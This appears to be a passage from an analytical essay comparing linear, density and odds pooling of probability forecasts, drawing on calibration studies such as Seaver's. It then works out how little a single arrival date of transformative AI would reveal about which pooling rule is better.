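Seaver had groups of four answer questions whose answers were percentages. Each person gave a full distribution by choosing the centre and width of a curve. Seaver combined the curves with a linear pool and with what he called a conjugate model, which for these curves is exactly the density pool when the weights sum to 1. If the distributions are calibrated, 2% of the true answers should fall in their outermost 2% and half between their 25% and 75% quantiles.

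| | In the outermost 2% | In the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecast | 2% | 50% |
| Individuals | 25.1% | 28.7% |
| Linear pool | 5.0% | 52.4% |
| Density pool | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| Linear pool, after discussion | 16.1% | 34.4% |
| Density pool, after discussion | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The individual forecasters were badly overconfident. Their disagreement widened the linear pool to almost exactly the right width, but the density pool does not widen when the forecasts have different centres, so it stayed about as overconfident as the individuals. The linear pool was still not very informative. It scored 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for treating all percentages as equally likely. The density pool scored −0.058 and the individuals −0.186.

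Discussion made the linear pool's calibration worse. People moved towards one another, and the middle half of the pooled distribution narrowed from 27 percentage points to 16. Their best guesses improved somewhat, but not enough to justify the extra confidence. The compute models overlap so much that they resemble a group after discussion. If they are overconfident, linear pooling may offer less protection against this than Seaver's first result suggests.

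Cooke's expert studies also support preserving disagreement, since the linear pool passed the calibration test far more often than the quantile average. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed two earlier sets of interval estimates and found that several methods of combining people's intervals reduced overconfidence.

*Forecast combinations* reports that Busetti (2017) found averaging quantiles more accurate than either linear or logarithmic pooling when forecasts have large biases. Averaging dates can cancel errors in opposite directions, but biological anchors and Davidson's model both erred towards late dates, so their errors would not have cancelled.

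### What carries over to arrival dates

Most of these tests combine many people's answers to short-term questions. The average of a large crowd is often underconfident, partly because pooling calibrated forecasts has that effect, and extremizing corrects it. Three related models differ from a crowd because they share many assumptions and may not be calibrated. An extremizing factor that works for 78 Metaculus users, or for ten runs of an AI that hedges, is therefore weak evidence for which factor to use on the models.

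Weights probably matter for forecasts of transformative AI too, but they can't be found in the same way. Metaculus could favour recent forecasts because users had updated them on new information, and Peng and colleagues could fit weights to hundreds of resolved questions. Transformative AI has no resolved cases to fit weights to, and the nearest equivalent to favouring recent forecasts is rerunning an old model with current growth rates.

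The arrival of transformative AI will not settle which rule was better either. The table gives the probability of arrival in each period under each equal-weight pool of the three models. The last column shows how strongly arrival in that period would favour one pool over the other.

| Arrival | Linear pool | Odds pool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 26.0% | 20.5% | 1.27 to 1 for the linear pool |
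| 2031–2050 | 37.3% | 45.1% | 1.21 to 1 for the odds pool |
| 2051–2100 | 22.7% | 21.3% | 1.07 to 1 for the linear pool |
| Later or never | 14.0% | 13.1% | 1.07 to 1 for the linear pool |

Someone who starts with no preference between the two pools would move to at most 56% in favour of one of them. The years so far provide even less evidence. If the Direct Approach gave 20% for arrival by the end of 2026 and the other two models gave 3% each, reaching 2027 without arrival would favour the odds pool by only 1.03 to 1. Extremizing is a little easier to test because it changes the forecast more. With an extremizing factor of 1.415 and an even-odds baseline, arrival after 2100 or never would favour the linear pool over the extremized odds pool by 2.2 to 1, the largest ratio for any of the four periods.

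If one of the pools is calibrated for forecasts like these, each case adds an average of about 0.0145 to the log odds in that pool's favour. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of 3.0, or about 200 independent technologies with forecasts that disagree in the same way.

Scoring the pools at several dates does not solve this problem, because one arrival date determines all the scores. If the technology arrives in 2035, the odds pool will have the better Brier score for 2030, 2050 and 2100. If it arrives in 2028, the linear pool will have the better score for 2030, and the odds pool will still have the better score for the two later dates.

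A single arrival date is much better evidence about the models than about the pooling rules. Arrival by 2030 would favour the Direct Approach over biological anchors by 57 to 8, or about 7 to 1, but would favour the linear pool over the logarithmic pool by only 1.27 to 1. The linear pool would score better only because it is closer to the highest of the three forecasts for 2030.
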